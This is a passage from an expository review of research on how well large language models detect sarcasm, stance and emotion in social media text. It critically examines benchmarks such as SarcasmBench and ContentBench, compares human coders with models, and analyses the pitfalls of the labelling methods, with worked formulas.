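Six years later, *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven LLMs with smaller models trained on labelled examples from each dataset. It used the SemEval tweets and five other collections, whose labels came from hashtags, coders or the people who wrote the posts. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of 0.765 on the SemEval tweets, ahead of 0.720 for RoBERTa, one of the smaller models. On tweets labelled by the people who wrote them, it had 0.398 against RoBERTa's 0.635. Zhang and colleagues concluded that LLMs still did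 worse than the trained models, which were ahead on average.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the two groups' scores on the author-labelled tweets don't seem to measure the same thing. RoBERTa's scores are probably averages over both classes, since its accuracy would be about 91%, not the reported 79%, if its precision and recall described only the sarcastic class. The LLMs' scores describe only the sarcastic class, which is much harder to score well on when about one tweet in eight is sarcastic. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than RoBERTa on the SemEval tweets, where both models' scores describe the ironic class.

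### How Haman built ContentBench

The largest recent test is ContentBench, from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026). Haman designed it to show whether cheap models can do the interpretive coding that social scientists give to people. Its first dataset contains 1,000 invented social media posts about fictional academic papers, each in one of five categories: sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral query (a request for clarification) and procedural statement (a description of standard scientific practice).

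GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half of the posts. Haman asked them for posts of about 80 words, without hashtags or emoji, that a human expert would find easy to interpret but a language model would probably mislabel. Haman also told them to exploit known weaknesses of language models, such as relying on keywords and interpreting text literally. For sarcastic critique, this meant pairing lavish praise with weak evidence.

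GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 then each labelled every candidate post separately, and Haman kept a post only if all three agreed. Afterwards, he read all 1,000 posts with their labels to catch obvious mistakes. He describes this audit as a sanity check, not a substitute for agreement between several coders.

Half of the posts form a core set, with 100 from each category. The other half form a "hard-sarcasm" set of sarcastic critiques that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had mislabelled.

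In September 2025, Haman ran 59 low-cost models on both sets at temperature zero. They all received the same short prompt, which defined each category in one sentence and described sarcastic critique as positive language used ironically to criticise.

### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

On the core set, the 59 models found on average only 52% of the sarcastic critiques, compared with 93% to 96% of the posts in each of the other four categories. Few models were close to 52%. A quarter of the models found 14% or less of the sarcastic critiques, and another quarter found at least 92.5%.

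The hard set separates them further. Eight models recognised at least 99% of its posts, while fourteen recognised fewer than 10%.

| Model | Core set: F1 averaged over the five categories | Hard set: share of sarcasm recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.968 | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.990 | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.976 | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.874 | 53.4% |
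| GPT-4o-mini | 0.808 | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.717 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.742 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.667 | 1.0% |

Within a model family, larger models recognise sarcasm much better. Google's Gemma 3 recognised 1% of the hard sarcastic posts with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 53% with 12 billion and 97% with 27 billion. GPT-5 Mini missed 1% of the hard sarcasm, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano missed 95%. Price is a poorer guide to performance, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite recognised all 500 hard posts for about $1.18 per 50,000 posts, roughly half the cost of GPT-4o-mini.

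The weaker models missed the sarcasm in one core-set post about a study of whether small synchronised gestures predict how well a team performs. The writer is "genuinely thrilled" by the study and praises its result as exceptionally robust, "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". A robust finding survives changes to the analysis, but this one disappears when the researchers leave out a single person. The correlation is also weak, at 0.19, and its p-value of 0.048 is only just below the customary threshold of 0.05. The post nevertheless calls the paper a masterclass in demonstrating stability. Only 12 of the 59 models labelled the post sarcastic critique, and the other 47 labelled it genuine praise.

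Errors like this one would reverse a study's result. The core set has 100 posts of sincere praise and 200 critical ones, half of them sarcastic. A model that took all the sarcasm literally and made no other mistake would count 200 posts of praise and 100 of criticism, but would still label 80% of the set correctly. Llama 3.2 3B agreed with the reference labels on 76% of the core set, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 79.6%. A researcher might accept these figures without checking each category separately.

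### The effect of choosing clear cases

ContentBench leaves out ambiguous posts by design. The jury rejected only 18 of the 518 candidates for the core set. Most of the selection happened earlier, when Haman asked the generating models for a "perfect example" of a given category. Real commenters don't write to fit a category, and some are ambiguous on purpose.

Leaving out unclear cases can make a miss rate look far too low. Suppose a third of the sarcastic comments in a thread depend on context, as in the SemEval test data before the organisers removed such tweets. If a model catches 99% of the clear ones and half of those that depend on context, it misses about 17% of the sarcasm. A test with only clear cases would put its miss rate at 1%.

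Haman defends the selection by arguing that when a model disagrees with an unambiguous label, the model is probably wrong, whereas in ordinary test data the human label may be wrong. This is a good argument for using ContentBench to rule models out, since a model that recognises only 4% of the hard posts is a poor choice for a sarcastic thread. But people often disagree about sarcasm in real posts, and ContentBench does not test how a model handles those, so even a model that recognises all the hard posts may label ambiguous ones poorly.

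ContentBench posts also contain more of the evidence needed to recognize sarcasm than many comments do. In the gesture example, the praise and the fact that undermines it are a sentence apart, and a reader needs only some knowledge of statistics to connect them. For the flood comment from the previous section, the undermining fact is in the video rather than the text. The posts are also about 80 words long, which leaves more room for clues than a short comment does.

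Two of the three jurors also wrote the posts, so they were judging sarcasm in their own style. Haman points out that Claude Opus 4.1 also had to agree, which stops a generator from settling a label alone. All three could still make the same mistake, such as taking merely effusive praise for mockery. The only human check was one person's audit, and he saw each proposed label alongside the post, which makes a doubtful label easier to accept. Haman reports no scores for human coders, so the claim that people find the posts easy rests on the instructions to the generators and on his own reading.

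The jury also limits what the test can measure. Haman notes on the project's website, ContentBench's *Testing LLMs for Content Analysis*, that the jurors necessarily score 100% because the dataset includes only posts on which they all agreed. Models related to a juror might also have an advantage. Six of the ten highest-scoring models are Gemini models, as is one juror. But such an advantage can't explain the results as a whole. GLM 4 32B and Llama 4 Maverick, which come from other companies, agreed with the reference labels on more than 98% of the posts, while GPT-5 Nano, which is related to another juror, failed badly.

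Haman chose the hard set's posts because GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on them, so using them to compare newer models with GPT-3.5 Turbo would exaggerate progress. The core set is fairer for that comparison. Models with weaknesses similar to GPT-3.5 Turbo's will also do worse on these posts than on sarcasm in general, and GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, may be one of them. Its 26% is therefore not an estimate of how much sarcasm it would catch in an ordinary thread.

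All of the posts are in English and about research, with no city-specific slang, emoji or romanised text. *The Register Gap* (2026), a paper on Nigerian public discussion, points out that switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, and that sarcasm tests made only from English posts do not capture this.

### Models that find too much irony

Since every post in the hard set is sarcastic, a model that answered "sarcastic critique" every time would score 100% there. The same model would have an average F1 of only 0.07 on the core set, which guards against this problem. But the core set's examples of sincere praise are meant to be straightforward. A stricter check would use praise that is slightly too warm for the occasion, or false for some reason other than irony.

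Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, used such cases. They wrote 14 versions of each of ten short stories, translated them into Chinese, and gave them to 300 people and ten LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the ContentBench jurors. In one story, a singer says after an opera that she and her colleague "gave a superb performance". Depending on the version, the evening was a triumph, went smoothly, went badly or was a disaster. In other versions, she says it to a strict director to avoid blame, which makes it a lie rather than irony.

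People judged irony correctly 74.6% of the time and the models 68.9%. Guo and colleagues then measured sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell irony from non-irony, separately from the criterion (c), the tendency to answer "ironic" when in doubt. Both are calculated from the hit rate (recall) and the false alarm rate. In the formulas, z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

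d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

People had a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.41, which correspond to a hit rate of about 87% and a false alarm rate of about 38%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at distinguishing ironic cases from the others, with a d′ of 2.07. But the models' c values ranged from −1.33 to −1.65. At Gemini's d′, any c in that range implies that it recognised over 99% of the ironic cases but also called between 62% and 73% of the others ironic.

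Comparing the versions of the story shows where the false alarms come from. When the performance merely went smoothly and the applause was polite, the models' average irony rating was already 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to at least 0.93 once one singer went off-key. People's ratings climbed gradually and reached only 0.85 when the performance was a complete disaster. The models also correctly identified that the singer who lied to the director wanted to be believed, but lowered their irony ratings much less than people did. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a conflict between the situation and the words, and give too little weight to the speaker's intention.

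The test used only ten stories, and the results could differ in English or on real comments. But they show a weakness that ContentBench would barely reveal. The weakness also appears on the SemEval tweets, where *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemini model with a basic prompt called nearly everything ironic.

### What the high scores refute

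Despite these limits, ContentBench is strong evidence against the general claim that LLMs cannot recognise sarcasm. Its sarcastic posts use the vocabulary of praise, so a model that relies on positive words will label them as praise, and many of the 59 models did. Eight models recognised at least 99% of the hard posts. All eight also had an average F1 of at least 0.95 on the core set, so they weren't simply labelling all praise as sarcastic.

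Recent papers still make such claims. *Sarc7* (2025), which introduces another sarcasm test, states that LLMs "generally perform poorly" at classifying sarcasm. *The Register Gap* (June 2026) cites SarcasmBench's 2024 finding that GPT-4, a model introduced in 2023, did worse than smaller trained models. It would also be wrong to generalise that current models classify sarcasm well, because GPT-5 Nano was current when it missed 95% of the hard posts.

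In *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) found that models with near-perfect accuracy on synthetic sarcasm did no better than random guessing on human speech. After examining and altering the models' internal states, they concluded that the models had picked up statistical traces of generated text instead of the cues that make a remark ironic.

This explanation fits ContentBench only in part. Its sincere posts come from the same two generators as its sarcastic ones, so signs of machine authorship alone would not separate them, but a stock formula for sarcasm might. In the published examples, the writer is "thrilled", "delighted" or "deeply impressed" by a paper, and ends by calling it a masterclass or a model of something. Haman did not pair these posts with sincere ones in the same style about strong studies, which would show whether the top models respond to the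 evidence or to the formula. In *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy (2025) gave GPT-4 and o3 several hundred stories, each in a neutral and a sarcastic form, and concluded that the models matched people, although these stories too were written for a test.

Results on real tweets also suggest that models do better than guessing on text written by people. On the SemEval test set, a model that called every tweet ironic would have an F1 of 0.57, well below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.765. Arslan tested ten newer models, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Sentiment Analysis Benchmark Testing* (June 2026). The test used 200 tweets from TweetEval, a collection that reuses the SemEval irony data. F1 scores ranged from 0.82 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.91 for GPT 5.5 and three others.

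Those scores probably overstate how well the models would do on new comments. The labels have been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. One of Arslan's examples of an ironic tweet also still contains "#not", the kind of hashtag that Van Hee and colleagues used to find ironic tweets. If many of the 200 tweets kept such a tag, a model could label them correctly from the tag alone. Arslan calls any of the ten models a safe starting point for work that depends on detecting irony or sarcasm, but 200 tweets of this kind are not enough evidence for that claim.

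The same models scored lower on emotion and sentiment. They scored 0.66 to 0.80 when choosing among anger, joy, optimism and sadness, and 0.72 to 0.75 when choosing among positive, negative and neutral. The scores are only roughly comparable because the tasks use different scoring formulas, but a current model that detects the irony in an English tweet may still get the writer's feeling wrong.

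## Real English posts checked against coders and authors

Some models score almost perfectly on ContentBench, which contains only posts with one sensible reading. Ordinary comments often have more than one, and a model's score then depends on whose reading the researcher treats as correct. Coders may disagree with one another about a comment, or they may all agree and still disagree with the person who wrote it.

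### Thirty-three people and eight models rate the same texts

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) had 33 people and eight LLM variants rate 100 short English texts. The people were mostly academics from 18 European countries, and they worked alone without looking anything up. Seven of the variants were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The eighth was GPT-4o with a longer prompt that had it play two raters and a judge. Every variant rated all the texts three times, on consecutive days in August 2024.

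The researchers wrote the texts or adapted them from existing collections instead of using real comments, and made each one understandable on its own. Raters scored 25 texts for each of four qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the sarcasm texts was "Oh great, another meeting. Just what I needed."

| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha among people | Krippendorff's alpha among LLMs |
|---|---|---|
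| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These figures measure agreement within each group, not between the models and the people. Bojić and colleagues compared the two groups by their average ratings. The sarcasm texts received an average rating of 3.75 from people and 3.89 from the models, a difference that chance could easily produce. The models rated emotional intensity lower than people did, at 3.19 against 3.44, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

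Two groups can have the same average and still disagree about every text. If half the texts were sarcastic, a rater who gave those a 5 and the sincere ones a 1 would have the same average as a rater who did the reverse. This is only a theoretical worry for sentiment, because the texts were blunt ("I hate everything about this product") and both groups were nearly unanimous. The similar averages for sarcasm, however, are almost no evidence that models and people found it in the same texts.

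The choice of texts also partly explains the low alpha for sarcasm. Because alpha corrects for chance, even small differences between raters lower it when most texts get similar ratings. The models' sarcasm ratings varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.70 for sentiment. Llama's sarcasm ratings had a mean of 4.11 and a standard deviation of only 0.31, so it can't have rated any text 1, "not sarcastic". Yet the researchers meant at least one text to be sincere, from a user delighted with an app's new features.

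Agreement would probably have been higher if the set had included more plainly sincere texts. The three students who labelled the SemEval irony tweets reached a kappa of 0.72, so 0.25 does not show how well people agree about sarcasm in general.

Some models also rated sarcasm inconsistently when given the same texts again. Bojić and colleagues measured consistency across each model's three rounds with a coefficient that is 1 when the ratings are identical. For sentiment, the coefficient was at least 0.99 for every variant. For sarcasm, it was 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for GPT-4 and slightly below zero for Gemini. Ratings that fall within a narrow range also lower the coefficient, but Gemini's were the most spread out of any model's, so its low score does reflect different ratings of the same texts from one day to the next.

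### What disagreement among people does to a model's score

When coders disagree, even a perfect model will get a poor score against any one of them. A simple calculation shows how poor. Suppose that half the comments in a set are sarcastic, that each comment has one correct reading, and that each coder finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two coders agree when both are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is one half, so

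kappa between two coders = 2[q² + (1 − q)²] − 1 = (2q − 1)²

A kappa of 0.25 between coders implies that q, the share of comments each coder labels correctly, is 0.75. A model that was always right would agree with one of these coders on 75% of the comments, which is a kappa of only 0.5. A model exactly as good as the coders would have a kappa of 0.25. A researcher with labels from a single coder would see a mediocre-looking 0.5 for the perfect model and could not tell that it had made no mistakes.

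Using more coders helps if their errors are independent. The majority of five such coders would be right about 90% of the time. Adding coders helps much less if people disagree because they read a comment differently. Bojić and colleagues intended "You've really outdone yourself this time" as strongly sarcastic, but it is also a normal way to thank a generous host. If 60% of readers find it sarcastic, the majority label is "sarcastic", and a model whose label matches the other 40% is marked wrong. In such cases, reporting the split and checking whether the model is also uncertain is more informative. The same choice arises with multilingual comments, on which local coders often disagree.

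Disagreement among coders cannot explain every low score, however. When people agree on a label and the model misses it, ambiguous text is a less likely cause.

### Confrontations on YouTube and Twitter

Green, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on comments in which people confront someone else online. The newest of these models dates from May 2024. The comments came from YouTube and Twitter (now X) in 2021. The paper reports 560 comments, but its counts for the seven categories add up to 647, so some comments may have had two labels.

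Each category is a tactic for objecting to what another user has written. In an ad hominem attack, the commenter insults the other user. In a "content threat", the commenter applies the same kind of insulting label to the other user's claim. "Space control" includes telling someone to be quiet or leave. Crowd workers supplied the reference labels. Each worker had trained on one tactic and answered yes or no for each comment.

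The researchers wrote four prompts:

- Prompt 1 named the seven tactics, gave an example comment for each, and asked the model to pick one.
- Prompt 2 replaced the names with definitions and kept the examples.
- Prompt 3 was like prompt 1 but also allowed the answer "No Match".
- Prompt 4 defined one tactic at a time and asked for a yes or no with a reason, much as the crowd workers' instructions had done.

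GPT-4's scores depended on both the tactic and the prompt.

| Tactic | Comments | Crowd workers' alpha | GPT-4's F1, lowest to highest of the four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical threat | 17 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Self control | 27 | 0.72 | 0.45–0.77 |
| Space control | 40 | 0.78 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Ad hominem | 270 | 0.65 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Logical disqualification | 146 | 0.63 | 0.45–0.68 |
| Moral corruption | 60 | 0.56 | 0.30–0.50 |
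| Content threat | 87 | 0.76 | 0.14–0.41 |

Green and colleagues compare F1 with alpha and count an F1 above the alpha as a success for the model. The two scales measure different things, so only the rankings are worth comparing. Moral corruption was hard for both people and GPT-4. Content threats were easy for people, whose agreement on them was second-highest, but no model had an F1 above 0.41 on them with any prompt. The set-up may explain part of this contrast, since each crowd worker judged a single tactic and never had to choose between a content threat and an ad hominem attack.

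The published precision and recall also show that a study's count of content threats would depend heavily on the prompt. With prompt 2, GPT-4 found 7 of the 87 content threats and flagged about 11 comments in total. With prompt 4, it found 64 but flagged about 370 comments. A researcher who counted the flagged comments would report about an eighth of the true number with prompt 2 and more than four times the true number with prompt 4.

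GPT-4o did at least as well as the older models on most tactics with the first three prompts, then did much worse with prompt 4, where it identified no physical threats. Green and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model too specialised for the task. But GPT-4o had an F1 of at least 0.86 for physical threats with each of the other prompts, so it could recognise them. The yes-or-no format or the way the researchers extracted the answers is a more likely cause.

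### Euphemisms, internet language and the target of an attack

GPT-4's written reasons for its prompt 4 answers suggest some of what went wrong. One comment read "LETS GO BRANDON!!", a coded vulgar insult to Joe Biden. The crowd workers labelled it an ad hominem attack, while GPT-4 explained that the writer seemed to be "cheering on or supporting someone named Brandon". The phrase dates from October 2021, and the original GPT-4's training data mostly ended a month earlier, so the model may never have seen it used as an insult. In a study of stance towards Biden, a model that misread the comment this way would label an opponent as having no stance.

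A term's age cannot explain all the errors. "Snowflake" was a common insult for supposedly oversensitive people long before 2021. When one commenter called another user a snowflake and a liar, GPT-4 labelled the comment a content threat, citing the word "liar". Another commenter told a user to "stfu and go away", adding that murder and crime mattered more than being called racist. The coders recognised "stfu" as "shut the fuck up" and chose space control. GPT-4 chose content threat, and Green and colleagues suspect that it reacted to "murder", "crime" and "racist". GPT-4 also missed the insult in a row of clown and sheep emoji.

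The most frequent confusion was over whom or what a comment attacks. One writer notes that another user supports Trump and asks, "How much more dimwitted can you get?" This insults the user, but GPT-4 treated it as an attack on what the user had written. The researchers did not have the comments being replied to, so neither the model nor a reader of the data could check what prompted the insult.

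GPT-4's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it chose a label, and Green and colleagues themselves regard them as rationalisations after the fact. One answer they count as an error is also defensible. A commenter recalls Thomas Jefferson's prediction of regular revolutions and adds, "I'm ready." GPT-4 answered that the comment implied readiness for drastic action but threatened no particular person. The researchers call this a contradiction, but the answer would be correct under a definition that requires a specific victim.

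### Two Reddit studies of stance

Two studies from November 2026 used LLMs to measure which side Reddit users take in a dispute. In both, the model agreed fairly well with the human labels, but those labels came from one or two people.

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied posts about building data centres. Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds agreed on labelling rules, then labelled 300 posts as favour, against or neutral, with a kappa of 0.786. The researchers put the same rules into a prompt with six reasoning steps and tested it on DeepSeek v3.1, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 and Llama 3. DeepSeek v3.1 did best, with an average kappa of 0.656 against the two reviewers.

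Koyama and colleagues describe this as 83% of the human ceiling. Agreement between two people is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it. By the formula above, which is only approximate for three unequal classes, a model that always found the correct reading would reach a kappa of about 0.89 with each reviewer. The model therefore had more room to improve than "83%" suggests.

The reviewers and the model can agree on a label and still get the poster's stance wrong, because both follow the same rules. One rule assigns "against" to any post reporting that a data centre has been rejected, even if the poster is only sharing the news. Another assigns "favour" to any post that mentions a benefit, so the favourable posts include investment tips about companies that stand to profit from data centres.

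The model labelled 246 of the 798 posts as against data centres, 96 as in favour and 456 as neutral. It was least precise on the favourable label. When the researchers read those 96 posts for common themes, they kept only 12 and dropped the rest because they fitted no theme or did not actually support data centres. The paper does not report how many were dropped for each reason. If half of the 96 were mislabelled, opposing posts would outnumber favourable ones by about five to one, instead of the reported 2.6 to one.

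The researchers grouped the 102,328 comments by the stance of the post above them, without labelling the comments themselves, and found 8.5 times as many under opposing posts as under favourable ones. This measures how much discussion the posts attracted, but it doesn't show that the commenters were opposed. One comment quoted from under an opposing post defends evaporative cooling, a common method in data centres, as the most environmentally friendly way to remove heat.

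In *Whose Side Are You On?* (Oded, 2026), a single annotator who knew the conflict read 1,057 comments about the Israel-Gaza war and individually labelled 462 as pro-Palestinian, 309 as pro-Israel and 286 as undefined. GPT-4o mini matched the annotator's label on 87.0% of them with a refined prompt and on 83.6% with a simpler prompt that contained no examples. The refined prompt's F1, weighted by class size, was 0.88.

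If the model used the three labels about as often as the annotator did, chance agreement would be about 35%, and 87% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.80. This is higher than the figure for data centres, but the reference is weaker. As Oded points out, all of these figures measure consistency with one annotator. Without a second annotator, nobody can tell whether the model mislabelled the other 13% of comments, the annotator did, or the comments support both labels. Koyama's two reviewers disagreed on some posts even after writing the rules together.

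The 87% figure covers all comments together, so it could also hide poor performance on sarcastic ones, which the annotator labelled by the side they took. GPT-4o mini missed most of the hard sarcastic posts in ContentBench. If a tenth of the Reddit comments were sarcastic and the model mislabelled half of those, it would still reach 87% overall by labelling 91% of the others correctly.

Oded labelled the full collection of 2.7 million comments with a smaller, cheaper classifier trained on GPT-4o mini's labels. This classifier matched the annotator less well than GPT-4o mini did, with an average F1 of 0.79. It labelled 12.9% of the pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian, but only 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian comments as pro-Israel. A classifier trained this way can learn the LLM's errors, so comparing the LLM with the annotator doesn't by itself validate the final counts.

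### Sarcasm as its author meant it

Oprea and Magdy tested the best sarcasm detectors of the time on *iSarcasm*, their collection of tweets labelled by the people who wrote them. The detectors scored lower on it than on older collections, whose labels came from hashtags or outside readers. Oprea and Magdy concluded that the older collections might be biased or contain mostly obvious sarcasm.

They distinguished intended sarcasm, which exists from the author's point of view, from perceived sarcasm, which exists from a reader's. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) adds that readers whose background differs from the author's may miss intended sarcasm. Readers may also miss it for lack of context, as with the sarcastic thanks at the book signing. Sometimes readers instead hear mockery in a sincere but effusive compliment.

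Scored against coders' labels, a model is correct if it reads the thanks as sincere and incorrect if it reads the compliment as sincere. Authors' labels reverse both results. Both scores are valid, but a high score on one kind of label does not imply a high score on the other. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was much lower on author-labelled tweets than on the SemEval tweets, which is consistent with this, although the rarity of sarcasm in the author-labelled tweets also contributed to the gap.

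Researchers have continued to collect labels from the people who wrote the posts. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022), a competition on intended sarcasm in English and Arabic, used such labels and drew 60 teams. These labels take more work to collect than coders' labels because researchers have to find the writers and persuade them to take part.

### Emotions as their authors labelled them

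Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how authors, readers and LLMs label emotions. They recruited 123 authors in the United States through a crowdsourcing platform, aiming for about ten people in each combination of three age groups, two genders and three racial groups. Each author uploaded screenshots of at least five of their own posts from the past year and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". This produced 729 posts, more than half of which included images.

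Six other people then labelled each post using the same list of labels. Three were "in-group" readers, who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three were "out-group" readers, who differed from the author on at least two of these. Five models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) received the same screenshots and nearly the same instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels.

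| Majority vote of | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in-group readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three out-group readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These figures are averages over the emotions. The LLMs agreed with the authors more than other people did, but they still missed half of the emotions the authors had chosen, and about three in five of the emotions they assigned were not among the author's. Cohen's kappa with the authors ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions, for both people and models. For at least half of the posts, the vote of the three out-group readers included none of the author's emotions.

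Most of the models' advantage is in recall, and the voting rule may account for some of it. An emotion counted for the human readers only if at least two of the three had ticked it. If only one reader ticked "annoyance" and only one ticked "disappointment", neither emotion counted, although both readers had noticed that the author was unhappy. The models generally agreed with one another more than people did, so they probably lost fewer labels this way. In-group readers averaged 0.39 recall when scored individually, compared with 0.29 for their vote, although the two figures are averaged differently. The models' lead over a single careful reader is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

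Both people and models still differed substantially from the authors when Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven, so fine distinctions between similar emotions do not explain the mismatch. Readers did best when the words named the feeling, as in posts containing "happy" or "thank you", and worst when the text gave few clues or they lacked its context. For example, one author introduced a pet, "Toki", with a smile and said he was a ringneck dove. In the earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues list the author's labels as love, excitement and optimism, but the words express little of this.

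Humour also led authors and labellers to disagree. One author joked about searching the web for how to attend a house party and what normal people talk about, and labelled the post with embarrassment and nervousness. The other labellers also chose nervousness, but added amusement, confusion and optimism. Readers who label a self-mocking post with amusement are describing its effect on them or the writer's tone, while the writer may be describing the anxiety behind it.

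Some of the authors' own labels looked careless to the researchers, who kept them because nobody else can verify what a person felt. One author labelled a post "neutral" although it gave a stranger kind advice and wished them luck; the readers labelled it "caring" and "optimism".

Individual readers who shared a background with the author had an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for those who didn't. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would make little difference in practice. Adding the author's age, gender and race to the LLMs' prompt produced a statistically significant change in F1, but the median stayed at about 0.4.

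Readers identified only a minority of the authors' emotions, so even close agreement between an LLM and a team of coders is weak evidence of how angry or sad the commenters were. The five models all date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may identify the authors' emotions more accurately.

### Profiles built from past posts

Past posts might supply some of the missing context. *Exploring Author Context* used earlier tweets to represent each author's habits, although the researchers could retrieve only 701 of the 3,200 tweets in one collection along with the users' timelines. LLMs allow a simpler method, in which one model summarises a person's earlier posts in plain language and another reads the summary before labelling a new post.

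*Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether user profiles help models identify political leaning, using posts from an old American political forum whose users had declared their affiliations. The researchers labelled Democrats and liberals "left" and Republicans and conservatives "right", and dropped everyone else. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a profile of each user from earlier posts, covering favourite topics, style, whom the user praised or criticised, and probable political leaning. Seven models then classified the writers of 200 other posts as left or right, with and without the profiles.

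| Model | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 35.5% | 74.0% | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.5% | 72.0% | 30.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 37.0% | 66.0% | 29.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34.5% | 63.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 60.0% | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.5% | 67.0% | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0% | 53.5% | 17.5 |

The accuracies without a profile are suspiciously low. Random guessing would score about 50%, because every author had declared themselves left or right and the researchers balanced the test posts. The prompt is probably the reason. Sucu and colleagues describe the task as a choice between two labels, but the prompt they printed also allowed "UNKNOWN", which could never be correct.

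The paper does not report how often the models chose it, but the accuracies give some bounds. If a model answers "unknown" for a share u of the posts and is right on a share c of the rest, then

accuracy = (1 − u) × c

Assuming that the models were right at least half the time when they named a side, Claude must have answered "unknown" for between 15% and 57.5% of the posts, and GPT-4o mini for between 32% and 66%.

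Some of the reported improvement almost certainly comes from models answering "unknown" less often once they had a profile. Suppose Grok answered "unknown" for half of the posts it saw without a profile. It would then have been right on 71% of the others, and tossing a coin for the unknown half would have brought its overall score to 60.5%. Measured against that score, the profile would have added 13.5 points instead of 38.5. The real share of "unknown" answers could be higher or lower. Declining to answer is often sensible, since a short post about forum etiquette may contain no sign of its author's politics.

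The profile also nearly reveals the answer. One of its fields states whether the user leans left or right, so a model could ignore the new post and copy that field. A fair control would give the models the profile without the post. If they scored just as well, the profile would have identified the author without helping the models interpret the post.

Sucu and colleagues also tried different ways of choosing past posts and concluded that choosing political ones matters more than using many. Their evidence is weak. Accuracy was 70.2% with 50 posts selected for political content and 70.6% with 20 posts chosen at random. Each figure comes from at most 250 test posts, so differences of a few points could be chance. For the same reason, Grok's 74% on 200 posts is not clearly better than the 68.5% that Malouf and Mullen reached on this forum in 2008 with a simple classifier and a record of who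 quoted whom.

A larger problem for stance research is that nobody labelled the stance of the posts. The reference label was the author's political affiliation, which stays the same whatever the author writes about. For example, if a conservative who opposed the Iraq war posted a furious attack on it, the post's stance would be against the war, and perhaps also against the Republican president who started it, but the only correct answer in this test would be "right".

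A profile could even make stance labels worse. If it describes the conservative who attacked the war as a loyal Republican, a model might read his sincere criticism as sarcasm or label the post as support. A profile is more useful for a sarcastic post such as "Great, another tax cut for the rich", where knowing that the author usually attacks tax cuts is evidence that the praise is insincere. A test of author context for stance would need people to label the individual posts, and enough posts in which authors depart from their usual side.

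## Experiments that mix languages on purpose

A real Hindi-English comment has no English version to compare it with, so if a model mislabels it, the cause could be the mixing, the sarcasm, the topic or a video that the model never received. Some researchers therefore start with labeled text in one language, replace part of it with words from a second language, and run the same model on both versions. The content stays the same, so a change in the score should come from the mixing.

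This method assumes that the label survives the rewriting. That is fairly safe for "What is the capital of Peru?" but riskier for a joke, because a clumsy translation can remove whatever made it a joke. The model may then be right about the new version and still lose a point. Suppose that a model labels a share a of the texts correctly in a two-class task, and that rewriting has made a share f of the labels wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent,

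measured accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

A model that is right 70% of the time would score 68% if 5% of the labels had become wrong, and 64% if 15% had. A researcher would attribute the drop to language mixing, even though the model handled the mixed text as well as the original.

### Foreign nouns in comprehension tests

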